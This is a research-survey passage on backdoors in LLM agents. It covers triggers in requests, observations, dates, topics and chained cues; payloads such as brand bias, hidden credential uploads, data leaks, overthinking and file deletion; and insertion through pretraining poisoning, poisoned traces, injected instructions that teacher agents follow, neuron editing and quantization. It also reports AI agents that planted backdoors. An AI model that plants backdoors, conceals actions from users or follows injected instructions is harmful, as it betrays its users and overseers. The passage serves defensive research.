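A backdoor's payload can itself be an attack on availability. In a large poisoning experiment by Souly and colleagues, the payload was a denial of service. A trigger can also make a model think for much longer than it needs to.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BadThink*, planted a backdoor of this kind in six models that solve mathematics problems. They altered 10% to 40% of the fine-tuning examples to pair the trigger with very long reasoning and the correct answer. The trigger made the models' reasoning 7 to 18 times longer on a set of harder problems and 30 to 64 times longer on simpler school problems, where the normal reasoning is short. They counted the attack as successful when the reasoning was more than twice its usual length, and poisoning 10% of the examples was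 enough for it to succeed every time in the two models tested at that level.

Without the trigger, accuracy changed by less than eight percentage points in 22 of 24 comparisons. With the trigger, the two largest models stayed within eight points of their usual accuracy. Two smaller models lost more than 80% on the school problems in the version with the longest reasoning, so their users would have received wrong answers as well as slow ones. These results support Liu and colleagues' claim that the attack also preserves the final answer, but only for the larger models.

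The team also compared their backdoor with OverThink's planted problems on one of the larger models. The backdoor at least doubled the length of the reasoning in 94% of runs, compared with 20% for the planted problems. *BadReasoner* (2025) describes a similar backdoor that lets the attacker adjust how much extra reasoning the model does. Neither study tested agents that use tools, where longer reasoning could delay every step.

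Whether an operator would notice such a backdoor depends on how often the trigger appears. If a share $p$ of tasks contains it, and each of those costs $A$ times the usual amount, the average cost per task is multiplied by

$$1 + p(A - 1).$$

This assumes that the affected tasks would otherwise have cost the average amount. If the trigger multiplies a task's cost by 17 and appears in one task out of 1,000, the average cost rises by 1.6%, which could pass for an ordinary fluctuation. If it appears in every task, the bill is 17 times as high. An attacker who knows the trigger could leave it unused for months, then send thousands of triggered requests on the company's busiest day. The attack would be obvious by then, but it would already have slowed the service.

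### Damage small enough to look like noise

An availability attack without a trigger can also stay hidden if it is mild. Suppose an attacker lowers the success rate of the company's agent from 90% to 89.5%. The agent then completes about 50 fewer tasks a week, a drop of less than twice the standard deviation of 30. A manager looking at a single week would have little reason to investigate.

The losses add up to about 1,000 tasks over 20 weeks. If the company compares those weeks with the 20 before them, chance would typically account for a difference of only about 190 tasks, so the decline becomes clear. This calculation assumes that nothing else has changed, but the company may have updated its model or taken on new customers. Either could explain a drop of half a percentage point, so long-term monitoring can show that an agent has become worse without showing that somebody caused it.

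### The trigger and the harm are separate

An attack can be both a backdoor and an availability attack, because "backdoor" describes how a behaviour got into the system and when it appears, while "availability attack" describes the harm. This overlap is easy to miss in the usual contrast, where jailbreaks defeat a model's refusals, backdoors secretly make it misbehave and availability attacks stop it from working.

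| Type of harm | Behind a planted trigger | Without a planted trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes a wrong action | The backdoor that uploads a user's credentials | An injected instruction to carry out an irrelevant action |
| The agent fails, slows down or costs too much | The overthinking backdoor of Liu and colleagues | The loop attack of Zhang and colleagues |
| The model gives forbidden answers | The secret word of Rando and Tramèr | An ordinary jailbreak |

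Published classifications sometimes mix when an attack happens with what it damages. Xu and Parhi divide attacks into those on the training phase, those on the inference phase (when the model is in use), and "Availability & Integrity Attacks". The first two categories describe timing and the third describes damage, so an overthinking backdoor fits under both training and availability. NIST's report separates the attacker's goal from the technique, but its discussion of poisoning includes cases that span the usual categories, such as a trigger word that makes a model produce useless output.

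Zhou and colleagues' altered tool server is harder to classify because it has no effect until an agent calls the tool, and the agent works normally the rest of the time. The call counts as a trigger only if a backdoor can exist outside the model's weights. The distinction between backdoors, jailbreaks and availability attacks describes typical attacks well, but classifying an unusual one requires knowing what sets it off as well as what harm it does.

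## What can act as the trigger, and what does the agent then do?

A backdoor's trigger can be in anything the agent reads, including files, search results and the record of its own earlier steps. The hidden behaviour it sets off can be any action the agent's tools allow.

### Three forms from 2024

Yang and colleagues described three forms of agent backdoor in 2024, and later papers such as *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) refer to them. In a query attack, the trigger is in the user's request. In an observation attack, it is in something the environment returns, such as a page of search results. In a thought attack, the agent takes different intermediate steps but still gives the correct final answer.

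The attacker creates all three by altering the traces on which the agent trains. A clean trace is a request $q$ followed by steps $ta_1$ to $ta_N$, each a thought and an action, the last of which includes the answer. The poisoned traces look like this, with a hat over each altered part:

| Form | Poisoned trace |
|---|---|
| Query attack | $(\hat{q}, ta_1, \dots, ta_j, \hat{ta}_{j+1}, \dots, \hat{ta}_N)$ |
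| Observation attack | $(q, ta_1, \dots, ta_j, \hat{ta}_{j+1}, \dots, \hat{ta}_N)$, with $j \geq 1$ |
| Thought attack | $(q, \hat{ta}_1, \dots, \hat{ta}_{N-1}, ta_N)$ |

Here $j$ is the number of normal steps before the agent misbehaves. In a query attack it can be zero, as when a shopping agent adds a brand name to its first search. It is larger in an example from Yang and colleagues, where a user asks an agent to delete one file and the agent finds the right folder normally, then deletes everything in it. In an observation attack $j$ is at least one, because the agent has to act before the environment can return anything.

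The names are slightly confusing because "query" and "observation" describe where the trigger is, while "thought" describes what the payload changes. The attacker chooses the trigger's location and the payload separately. When Yang and colleagues tested a thought attack, for example, the trigger was a request for a translation, so it was in the user's request, as in a query attack.

### How the Llama 2 agents learned

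Yang and colleagues tested the query and observation attacks on Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model now long out of date. They trained it on 1,866 traces from six kinds of task, including 351 from a simulated shop, plus as many as 50 poisoned traces. In the query attack, a request for sneakers made the agent search only for one brand. In the observation attack, the agent searched normally, but if that brand appeared in the results, the agent bought it without properly considering the others. The table shows the attack success rate on 100 requests for sneakers.

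| Poisoned examples | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the request | 37% | 51% | 73% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Trigger in the search results | 17% | 48% | 49% | 50% | 78% | 78% |

Forty poisoned examples made up about 2% of all the training data, but 10% of the shopping examples.

The agent learned the observation attack less well, and a clean agent already showed the target behaviour 9% of the time, so the real gap is wider than the one in the table. Yang and colleagues conclude that a trigger in an observation is harder for the agent to pick up, though they did not test why. This is probably because the request is short and comes first, so a trigger there lets the agent misbehave from its first action. In the observation attack, the trigger is one brand name on a crowded page, and the agent has to behave like a clean agent unless and until that name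 appears.

Starting the task normally may help an agent with the observation attack preserve its clean performance. Yang and colleagues found that these agents generally did better on ordinary tasks than agents with the query attack. They suggest that learning an abnormal first step disturbs how the agent begins other tasks. With 50 poisoned examples, for example, the query-attack agent completed 23.7% of database tasks and the observation-attack agent 26.0%, compared with 28.0% for the original clean agent. But two clean agents trained on slightly different data differed by six points on a set of household tasks, so gaps of a few points are weak evidence of damage.

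The purchases that the trigger affected matched the customer's request less well, as scored by the simulated shop. With 50 poisoned examples, the score for sneakers fell from between 62 and 65 for the clean agents to 48 in the query attack, and from between 55 and 64 to 40 in the observation attack. The favoured brand did not always have the right size or colour, and some agents kept clicking through its products until they ran out of turns. Most agents still completed the task, but the sneakers they bought were typically less suitable.

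A broader trigger was harder to learn. When Yang and colleagues extended the trigger beyond sneakers to shirts, boots and other goods the brand sells, 50 poisoned examples gave success rates of 68% for the query attack and 61% for the observation attack. They attribute the drop to clean training examples in which similar requests led to other brands. The narrower sneaker trigger also misfired occasionally. On 200 requests that did not mention sneakers, the query-attack agents bought the favoured brand once or twice, always when the customer had asked for shoes.

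### Who puts the trigger there

In *BadAgent*, Wang and colleagues classify triggers by how they reach the agent. In an active attack, the attacker types the trigger into the agent's instructions. In a passive attack, the attacker cannot give the agent instructions, so they place the trigger in material the agent will read. An active trigger made their command-line agent download and run a malicious program. With passive triggers, their web-browsing agent clicked an invisible button whenever a page contained it, and their shopping agent bought a particular product whenever the shop listed it.

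The passive attacks worked at least as well as the active one. Across three models and two fine-tuning methods, they succeeded in 91% to 100% of triggered cases, compared with 85% to 100% for the active attack. This seems to contradict the finding that triggers in observations are harder to learn. However, Wang and colleagues poisoned half of the fine-tuning data, which may be enough to make even a difficult trigger easy to learn. They also used different tasks for the two kinds of attack, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trigger's location.

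The triggered command-line agents were worse at the rest of their work, getting 37% to 69% of their other steps right, compared with 61% to 72% without the trigger. Some users would therefore have noticed that something was wrong.

A passive trigger can also be visual, since some agents operate a phone or computer by looking at screenshots. *AgentRAE* (2026) describes a backdoor in phone agents whose trigger is a notification, which the attacker can send at a chosen moment without touching the phone. In *VisualTrap* (2025), the backdoor affects how the agent finds things on the screen. The agent can write a correct plan but still click where the attacker chose, which happened about 90% of the time on average.

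Triggers designed for older text models can transfer badly to such agents. When *Hidden Ghost Hand* (2025) applied one to a phone agent, the attack succeeded 100% of the time, but a measure of the agent's ordinary performance fell from 97.0 to 74.6. A buyer who tested the agent would probably have rejected it because of that drop.

### Topics, places and dates

*Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) sorts recent triggers into explicit patterns that the attacker inserts, ordinary meanings, combinations of several triggers, and conditions that build up over time. The last three can occur without anyone typing an unusual word.

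Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, used topics as triggers. Each trigger was one to five ordinary words from one field, such as livestreaming, dementia care or machine-learning coursework, and a request set off the backdoor if it contained all of them in any order. The attack success rate was at least 94% for every model and field they tried, and rose slightly as they added words.

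Adding words also reduced false triggering. One-word triggers misfired on about 1% of 5,000 untriggered requests, and triggers of two or more words on at most 0.3%. But these were general-purpose requests, and most probably had nothing to do with livestreaming or dementia. A harder test would be a livestreamer's question that contains two of the three words.

A trigger can also depend on the user's circumstances. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) used place names, a range of network addresses, the language of the request and a formal writing style as triggers. They paired these with seven payloads, including deleting a file, emailing an outsider and transferring money. They report an attack success rate of about 100% and a false trigger rate of about 0% whichever trigger they combined with whichever payload, so knowing a backdoor's trigger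 is little help in predicting what the agent will do.

A date can act as a trigger without input from anyone. *Model-as-a-Trojan* reports that the credential-stealing agent in SilentCall behaved normally until the system clock reached a chosen year. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes earlier attacks that instead split the trigger across several rounds of conversation, so that no single message contains all of it.

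### An ordered series of cues

*Chain-of-Trigger* requires several cues in a fixed order. The attacker puts the first in the user's request, which makes a shopping agent take one wrong step. That step leads to a page containing the second cue, which prompts another wrong step, and so on until the agent buys the most expensive item. The condition for the $k$th wrong step is

$$C_k(t) = (tr_k \in o_t) \wedge (\{tr_1, \dots, tr_{k-1}\} = T_{\text{seen}}).$$

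Cue $k$ must be in the current observation $o_t$, and the agent must already have seen and acted on every earlier cue. If a cue is missing or out of order, the agent goes back a step.

With three cues and 393 test runs, the attack succeeded in 95% to 100% of cases at every step in all four text models. Incomplete sets of cues triggered the payload at most 4% of the time. The results are less clear for a model that reads images, because its success rate at the third step is 100% in one summary but 75% in the detailed breakdown.

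The paper's most surprising finding is that the backdoor sometimes made the agent better at its ordinary work. The table compares agents trained only on clean shopping traces with agents that also received the backdoor. In the harder test, the first page the shop should have returned was blank.

| Model | Clean, normal shop | Backdoored, normal shop | Clean, blank page | Backdoored, blank page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
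| AgentLM-7B | 56% | 68% | 59% | 61% |
| AgentEvol-7B | 78% | 80% | 55% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18% | 10% | 22% | 10% |

Only AgentLM and AgentEvol, which earlier training had adapted to this shop, showed the gain. The other two models did no better than their clean versions in either test, and mostly did worse.

The improvement probably comes from the training data rather than the backdoor. To make the agent ignore incomplete sets of cues, the researchers gave it many examples in which the correct response to an unexpected page was to step back. Those examples could also teach it to recover from a blank page. A fairer comparison would give the clean agents recovery examples too, without any malicious ones. A buyer would still see only the better scores, and might choose the backdoored agent for that reason.

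### A robot's own movements

The cues in *Chain-of-Trigger* come from outside the agent, while *Silent Sabotage* (Obidov, Akki and colleagues, 2026) used the agent's own past actions as the trigger. The agent steered a simulated four-legged robot out of a room and kept a list of its recent movements to avoid going in circles. A particular sequence of three movements made it stop.

This backdoor was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the robot controller's supplier gives the model, so it counts as a backdoor only under the broad definition. The researchers did not need to train anything, because the models followed the instruction. Across three robots, three rooms and three models, the robot failed to leave in 269 of 270 triggered trials. In the other trial, it started so close to a door that it left before the trigger came. Without the trigger, it escaped in about 89% of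 trials.

The researchers inserted the three movements into the robot's history by hand, after 20 steps, so the experiment shows that the models follow the hidden rule, but not how often a robot would make those movements in normal use. The paper mentions collisions as a possible payload, but the experiments only made the robot stop.

### From a worse purchase to a deleted file

A biased choice is the mildest kind of payload. The agent does its job but favours a brand or an expensive item. The user sees the result and may be unhappy with it, but a poor choice, such as an unsuitable pair of sneakers, looks like ordinary bad advice.

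An agent can use an unwanted tool without leaving any trace in the result. For example, a user who gets a correct translation has no reason to ask which service produced it. In their thought attack, Yang and colleagues wanted the agent to use one particular translation service out of three. They varied how many of 80 translation examples used that service, from none to all. The backdoored agents became more likely to choose it and completed about as many tasks as before. Yang and colleagues counted the cases in which the agent used only that service separately from those in which it used it at least once, because a single call lets the service's owner read the text.

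In a data leak, the agent sends out information that it already has permission to read. In Zhang and Pei's experiment, which used invented user profiles, the agents looked up stored details about the user, such as a name and location, and sent them to the attacker's server in a request that resembled a web search. The agents still answered the user's question, and scores on a general test of conversation fell by less than 1%. The attack needs an agent that can read stored personal data and contact arbitrary servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* calls these "realistic but avoidable" design choices, and treats the experiment as strong evidence that such leaks are possible, but not that they are common.

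Destructive and physically unsafe actions do the most immediate damage. Feng and colleagues tested attacks that made a coding agent delete a database and a driving agent stop suddenly. Such actions are also the most likely to draw attention. A company will investigate a missing database, but a leak can continue for months because the original data is still there.

The categories can overlap. Wang and colleagues point out that a browsing agent might click its trigger button repeatedly, which would waste computing power even if the button did nothing.

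### How one trigger affects later steps

Feng and colleagues describe the agent's feedback loop with the formula

$$x_{t+1} = x_t \cup \{p_t, m_t, o_t\},$$

where $x_t$ is everything the model can see at step $t$, $p_t$ is its latest plan, $m_t$ is what it has retrieved from memory and $o_t$ is the result of its latest tool call. The software adds all three to what the model sees next, whether or not an attacker has influenced them.

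Suppose a trigger on one web page leads a shopping agent to write a plan to buy only one brand. The next page may not contain the trigger, but the model can still read the plan, and even a clean model might follow it. The same applies to a false record from memory or a misleading tool result. Xu and colleagues therefore see agent backdoors largely as a problem of protecting the agent's stored state, since a trigger can remain there and take effect later.

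Zhang and Pei used this feedback to keep their backdoor active. The attacker's server replied with text on the trigger topic, and the agent repeated some of it in its answer. Those words stayed in the conversation and could set off the backdoor again on the next turn, even if the user had not mentioned the topic. The server's reply also nudged the agent to ask for details the attacker still lacked.

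An attacker could collect an estimated 7.8 or so of 10 personal details in five turns from a fully cooperative user. The estimate falls to 2.6 if each turn has a 50% chance that the user stays engaged and the trigger remains active, and to 0.8 if that chance is 25%. These figures are calculated from single-turn success rates, and the attack was not run on real users.

In *BackdoorAgent*, Feng and colleagues compared seven attacks on agents that answer questions, write code, drive and use the web, and grouped them by the stage where the trigger enters. For agents built on GPT models, they report "trigger persistence" of 43.58% for planning attacks, 77.97% for memory attacks and 60.28% for attacks through tools.

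Those figures are less direct evidence of persistence than their name suggests. The paper later reports the same three numbers as average attack success rates, and averaging the individual results reproduces them exactly. They measure how often the attacks achieved their goal, not how many steps a trigger's influence lasted. They also leave out the web agent, and including it would lower them to about 37%, 68% and 52%.

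Other models gave different results. Memory attacks averaged 55% on Claude and 39% on DeepSeek, and planning attacks on Claude averaged only 10%. The results for a single attack vary even more. The next table shows the success rate of BadChain, a planning attack in which the trigger inserts a false step into the model's reasoning.

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
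| Writing code | 1% | 42% | 61% |
| Answering questions | 17% | 26% | 24% |
| Driving | 14% | 49% | 58% |
| Using the web | 97% | 99% | 0% |

Claude was the most resistant of the three models on the first three tasks but almost completely vulnerable on the fourth, while GPT-4o mini showed the reverse. Testing these models only on code would therefore have ranked them wrongly for web use. The success of attacks through tools also varied by task. One attack succeeded in 4% of cases when GPT-5 mini was writing code and in 83% when it was driving.

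Feng and colleagues suggest that driving is especially vulnerable because each wrong action changes the situation the agent faces next, so small errors accumulate. This fits the GPT-5 mini result but doesn't explain the web results. The three headline percentages are therefore a poor guide to any particular agent.

### Secret triggers and common ones

The attacker also has to decide who will set off the backdoor. Yang and colleagues argue that a secret trigger mostly harms whoever is running the model, while a common one can also harm the ordinary users who set it off.

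A secret trigger lets the attacker choose the victim and the moment, and leave the backdoor unused until it is worth the risk. If the trigger is a random string, customers and testers are very unlikely to type it by accident. But the attacker has to get the trigger to the agent every time. An active trigger requires access to the agent's input, which a stranger may not have if the agent is a company's internal assistant. A passive trigger has to be in a web page, product listing or notification that the agent will read. Each use also leaves odd text or an unusual image in the records, and perhaps a clue to who put it there.

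With a common trigger, the attacker needs no further access, and the backdoor can affect thousands of people whom the attacker could never have reached individually. But the attacker can't choose whom it affects or stop it when someone becomes suspicious. Testers will also meet the trigger by chance. If one request in 100 is about headphones, 300 randomly chosen requests have a 95% chance of including at least one, since $1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$. The testers would still have to recognise a biased purchase, which is much harder to spot than a deleted database. A common trigger is therefore safer for the attacker when the payload is subtle.

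Common triggers may also need more poisoned data, because clean examples of the same kind of request can teach the agent the opposite behaviour. Yang and colleagues thought this had happened when they extended their trigger from sneakers to other goods.

Zhang and Pei used a combination of several ordinary words as the trigger. Each added word makes accidental discovery less likely, but also means that fewer users will set off the backdoor. They calculated success rates only on requests that contained all the words, so the rates don't measure how often real users would write such a request.

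A date trigger requires no access and gives the attacker some control over timing, but they have to choose the date in advance, and every copy of the agent may start misbehaving on the same day. Nobody has to supply a trigger like the robot's three movements either, but the attacker has almost no control over timing, because the robot might make those movements in its first hour of work or never.

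## How does a backdoor get into an agent?

Several organisations usually help make one agent. One company trains a general model on a huge collection of text, a stage known as pretraining. Another downloads that model, collects traces of agents at work and fine-tunes the model on them. Somebody may then compress the result to run on cheaper hardware and upload it to a public site such as Hugging Face. Anyone in this supply chain could plant a backdoor, and so could outsiders who supply some of the training data.

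| Stage | Who could interfere | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Anyone who publishes text online | Enough documents in the training data |
| Choice of base model | The model's publisher | A developer who adopts the model |
| Collection of traces | A data supplier or contractor | Control of some of the examples |
| Collection of traces | The owner of a website or tool | A data-collecting agent that reads their hidden instructions and follows them |
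| Fine-tuning | Whoever runs the training | Control of the data and the training |
| Compression | The publisher, or someone who repackages the model | A user who runs the compressed version |
| Storage and release | An employee or intruder | The ability to overwrite the weights |

These attackers have very different amounts of control. Someone who posts documents online doesn't know how a developer will use them and can't easily check whether the attack worked. A publisher can train and test a model repeatedly, then release only the version in which the backdoor works. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

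### Documents planted on the web

Pretraining uses more text than anyone could read, and much of it comes from web pages that anyone can write. Earlier research assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, an attacker would need to supply $sD$ documents to poison a training set of $D$ documents, where $s$ is the required share, so a larger training set would be harder to poison.

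Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed to install a backdoor stayed nearly constant as models and their training sets grew. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the data. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after seeing the trigger. At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Poisoning 0.1% of it would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

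The team chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining. An agent's payload has to be a valid action and has to survive the later training that teaches the model to follow instructions and use tools. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned web text could plant such a payload. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The payload downloaded and ran a program from the attacker's server.

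The largest agent reached a success rate of 92.7% when the trigger was a type of file path that a user might mention in an ordinary request. With a rare string of characters placed in other text alongside the request, the rate was 10.5%. However, Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the payload appeared at least once. If each attempt independently has a probability $p$ of producing the payload, the chance of at least one success is

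$$1 - (1 - p)^{32}.$$

An 8% chance per attempt would therefore give a success rate of about 93%, and a 0.35% chance would give 10.5%. The true average per attempt could be higher, because some prompts may set off the payload far more often than others. The team chose this measure because a working agent encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That makes sense for a payload that takes over a computer, but these figures aren't comparable with the single-attempt success rates in most other studies.

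The success rate also depended on the model's size and how the team wrote the poisoned documents. With the file-path trigger, it was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With another style of document, it was only 3.2% for the largest model.

The gibberish experiment does not show that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in an agent. In their smallest test, Hu and colleagues used 2,500 short documents, or about 500,000 tokens. That is slightly more text than the 420,000 tokens in the 250 longer documents of Souly and colleagues, which reliably made much larger models produce gibberish. Yet with the rare-string trigger, the payload appeared at least once in 32 attempts for just 1.4% of prompts. The exact figure means little, because it comes from a single training run and another run with 20 times as much poison reached only 0.8%.

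### Poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning uses much less data than pretraining, and its examples can show the exact action the attacker wants. Boisvert and colleagues tested an attack in which someone poses as a data supplier and mixes poisoned traces with clean ones. They started with 4,000 clean traces from a test called τ-Bench, in which a large model had successfully helped simulated customers of an online shop. The poisoned traces contained the leak of customer details described earlier.

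With 40 poisoned traces, the attack never succeeded. It succeeded in 1% of cases with 80 traces and in 97% with 100, which was 2.5% of the data. A developer who removed half of 200 poisoned traces could therefore still have a backdoor that worked almost every time, while removing another 20 might have disabled it.

The same team trained a web-browsing agent on about 45,000 examples, each pairing one page with one action. At least 225 poisoned examples were needed for any effect, and 454, or 1% of the data, gave a success rate of 99.1%. The web agent needed more poisoned examples than the retail agent, but they made up a smaller share of its training data.

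The trigger's wording also affected how often the attack succeeded. When 5% of the web data was poisoned, a trigger that read like ordinary page text succeeded in 98.2% of cases, while a string of random-looking identifiers of the same length succeeded in 8.4%. Raising the share to 25% increased the random trigger's success rate to 59.0% but made the agent noticeably worse at its tasks, where its success rate fell from 21.6% to 11.4%.

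Using a larger model did not protect against the attack. With 5% of the retail data poisoned, the success rate was 47% for a model with 3 billion parameters and over 99% for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

### Misleading the agent that collects the data

Many developers generate traces rather than buying them or paying people to write them. They have a strong model, called the teacher, carry out tasks, and then train a cheaper student model on the record of what the teacher did. This makes an attack possible even for someone who can't directly change the training data. Boisvert and colleagues call this attack environment poisoning.

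The attacker hides an instruction in a web page or tool output that the teacher reads. If the teacher follows the instruction, the collection software records the harmful action as part of a normal task. The developer then trains the student on that record, and the student learns to take the same action when it sees the same text. The attacker has to guess roughly how the teacher will behave, but needs no access to the developer's computers.

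In the retail experiment, the instruction came from a tool that appeared to keep a log for legal compliance, and 200 of the 4,000 training examples were poisoned. In the web experiment, the instruction was in a part of the page that human visitors would not see. Two additional models checked the web traces, one by inferring each trace's goal and the other by judging its quality. The 1,242 poisoned examples that still passed made up about 2.3% of the data.

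Like an ordinary prompt injection, this attack affects the agent that reads the hidden instruction, in this case the teacher. It also changes the weights of a different model, the student, and every copy of the student would have the same weakness. To measure the effect of training, Boisvert and colleagues tested the student on the same instruction before and after. The instruction's success rate rose from 17% to 100% for the retail agent and from 41% to 92% for the web agent.

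This answers the objection well but not fully. The trigger was the complete injected instruction, so the attacker would still have to get the finished agent to read it. A filter that recognises injected instructions might catch this trigger, but not an innocent request for headphones. The researchers conclude that the attack makes models more vulnerable to prompt injection.

The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of the poison. Training raised the student's completion rate from 22.6% to 43.8% on retail tasks and from 0.6% to 16.3% on web tasks. A model that can barely operate a browser may fail to carry out an attacker's instruction simply because it lacks the skill. Testing a student trained only on clean traces would separate the effect of the poison from the effect of greater capability.

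### Does the number or the share matter?

Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, using a backdoor that made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters comply with harmful requests. When they varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data, the number of poisoned examples again largely determined the attack's success. The backdoor changed what the model wrote, so it was still unclear whether the finding applied to tool calls.

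Pallakonda and colleagues tested this with SilentCall, the backdoor that uploads a user's credentials. They generated about 9,000 software-engineering conversations and made two versions of each. The benign version had an earlier date and the original tool calls. The poisoned version was identical except for the trigger date and one extra call. Because the agent's reply to the user was unchanged, it didn't mention the upload, and the trained agent learned not to mention it either. A model without this training that was shown the upload in its record mentioned it more than 90% of the time.

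Ordinary fine-tuning was enough to plant this behaviour. Adding reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for making the hidden call only when the trigger was present, changed the attack success rate by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

They then trained the smaller of their two models 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 benign ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if its attack success rate was at least 90%. The poisoned share of the data did not predict whether the backdoor installed. It never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when almost half of the data was poisoned, but it installed in many runs once there were about 1,000.

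Near that threshold, the results depended heavily on chance. Four training runs with the same mixture of data, differing only in their random choices, had attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%. Their training loss, the measure of error that developers usually watch, was almost identical. So the sharp jump between 80 and 100 poisoned traces in the retail experiment might come at a slightly different number if someone repeated the training.

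The thresholds also differ widely between attacks:

| Payload | Little or no effect | High success |
|---|---|---|
| Retail agent leaks customer data | 80 examples | 100 examples |
| Web agent leaks the user's goal | Fewer than 225 examples | 454 examples |
| Model writes gibberish | 100 documents | 250 documents |
| Coding agent uploads credentials | Fewer than 750 examples | About 1,000 examples in many runs |

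The number of poisoned examples needed is "near-constant" in that adding clean data doesn't raise it much for a particular attack, but it can differ between attacks. SilentCall may need more examples because its poisoned and benign conversations are so similar before the extra call that the model has to learn that one detail in the date matters. The training methods also differed. Pallakonda and colleagues trained a small set of added weights, while Boisvert and colleagues adjusted the whole model.

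### When the payload appears without its trigger

The share of poisoned data does affect whether the backdoor stays hidden. In the SilentCall experiments, there was a second threshold, at the point where poisoned examples began to outnumber benign ones. Beyond it, the model still learned to upload credentials but often did so without the trigger.

| Training data | Runs in which the backdoor installed | Of these, runs with a false trigger rate of 2% or less |
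|---|---|---|
| No more poisoned than benign examples | 36 | 31 |
| More poisoned than benign examples | 27 | 7 |

The benign examples probably teach the model when not to make the extra call. If they are in the minority, the model can match most of its training data by always making the call. The boundary isn't exact. Five of the 36 models on the side that favours the attacker still misfired more than 2% of the time, and seven of the 27 on the other side misfired 2% of the time or less.

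If $N$ is the number of poisoned examples and $B$ the number of benign ones, a SilentCall attacker therefore needs roughly

$$1{,}000 \leq N \leq B.$$

The lower limit is an absolute number of poisoned examples, so adding clean conversations doesn't stop the backdoor from installing. The added data raises only the upper limit, $N \leq B$, which allows up to half of the data to be poisoned, and it may even help to hide the backdoor. However, all the benign examples in these experiments closely resembled the poisoned ones, so the results don't show whether unrelated clean data would have the same effect.

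These limits mainly affect outsiders. A supplier who provides 500 conversations for somebody else's dataset may be unable to plant this backdoor. The publisher in Pallakonda and colleagues' scenario controls all the data and can generate another thousand conversations at little cost.

### Editing the weights directly

An attacker who can overwrite a model's weights may not need poisoned training data. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Lazarus that plants a backdoor by changing fewer than ten of a model's neurons. A neuron is a small unit inside the model that becomes more or less active depending on the text. Some neurons are dormant, meaning that removing them hardly changes the model's predictions.

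The Microsoft researchers edited a few dormant neurons. These stay almost inactive on ordinary text, but when the trigger is present they activate one after another, and each makes the model write the next token of the payload. A payload of $P$ tokens needs about $P$ neurons, so it has to be short, but even a short command can download and run a program of any length.

| Model | Neurons changed | Examples used to set the changes | Attack success rate |
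|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

The payload never appeared in the untriggered tests. The attack's success rates were clearly lower on the larger model, especially with few examples, though Zeng and colleagues call that model "equally vulnerable". The version of the method behind these results adjusts the edited weights with a few hundred small training steps, although they describe the method as working "without model training". This is still far less work than fine-tuning a whole model.

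An edited model produced exactly the right action in 40% of cases when the researchers moved it to agent software with an action format they had not used in preparing the attack. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's software may therefore have to prepare for several formats.

According to Zeng and colleagues, the central idea came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which discovered in February 2026 that it could edit dormant neurons individually and chain them together. The researchers then spent months developing the method and testing it on different models.

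Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (*TrojanMaxxing*, 2026) asked AI agents running Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to backdoor five small models that process both images and text. The agents examined each model's weights, edited some of them without any training, and designed a barely visible change to an image as the trigger. The backdoored models either rated harmful images as safe in 93% to 100% of triggered cases or misread text in images as the attacker wanted in 78% to 100%. The agents cost less than $30 per model to run.

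The researchers gave the agents detailed instructions, editing tools and a program that scored each attempt, although the paper's abstract describes the method as simply "asking an agent to do it". A safety filter stopped one of the six runs on image-moderation models. The target models had at most 4 billion parameters and did not call tools, so the experiment doesn't show that an AI agent could plant a harmful tool call in a larger model on its own. It does suggest that an attacker no longer needs to understand a model's internal workings to edit them.

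### Backdoors that appear after compression

Compression, or quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 9 billion weights takes up about 18 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 4.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which makes it practical to run on an ordinary computer. Quantization rounds every weight to one of a small set of values, so different models can become identical, just as 1.6 and 2.4 both become 2 when rounded to whole numbers.

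An attacker can use this to publish a model that is harmless until somebody compresses it. If $Q$ stands for compression, the attacker looks for published weights $\theta_{\text{pub}}$ that behave normally but satisfy

$$Q(\theta_{\text{pub}}) = Q(\theta_{\text{mal}}),$$

where $\theta_{\text{mal}}$ are the weights of a backdoored model. The user downloads the harmless version and creates the backdoored one by following a routine step in the setup.

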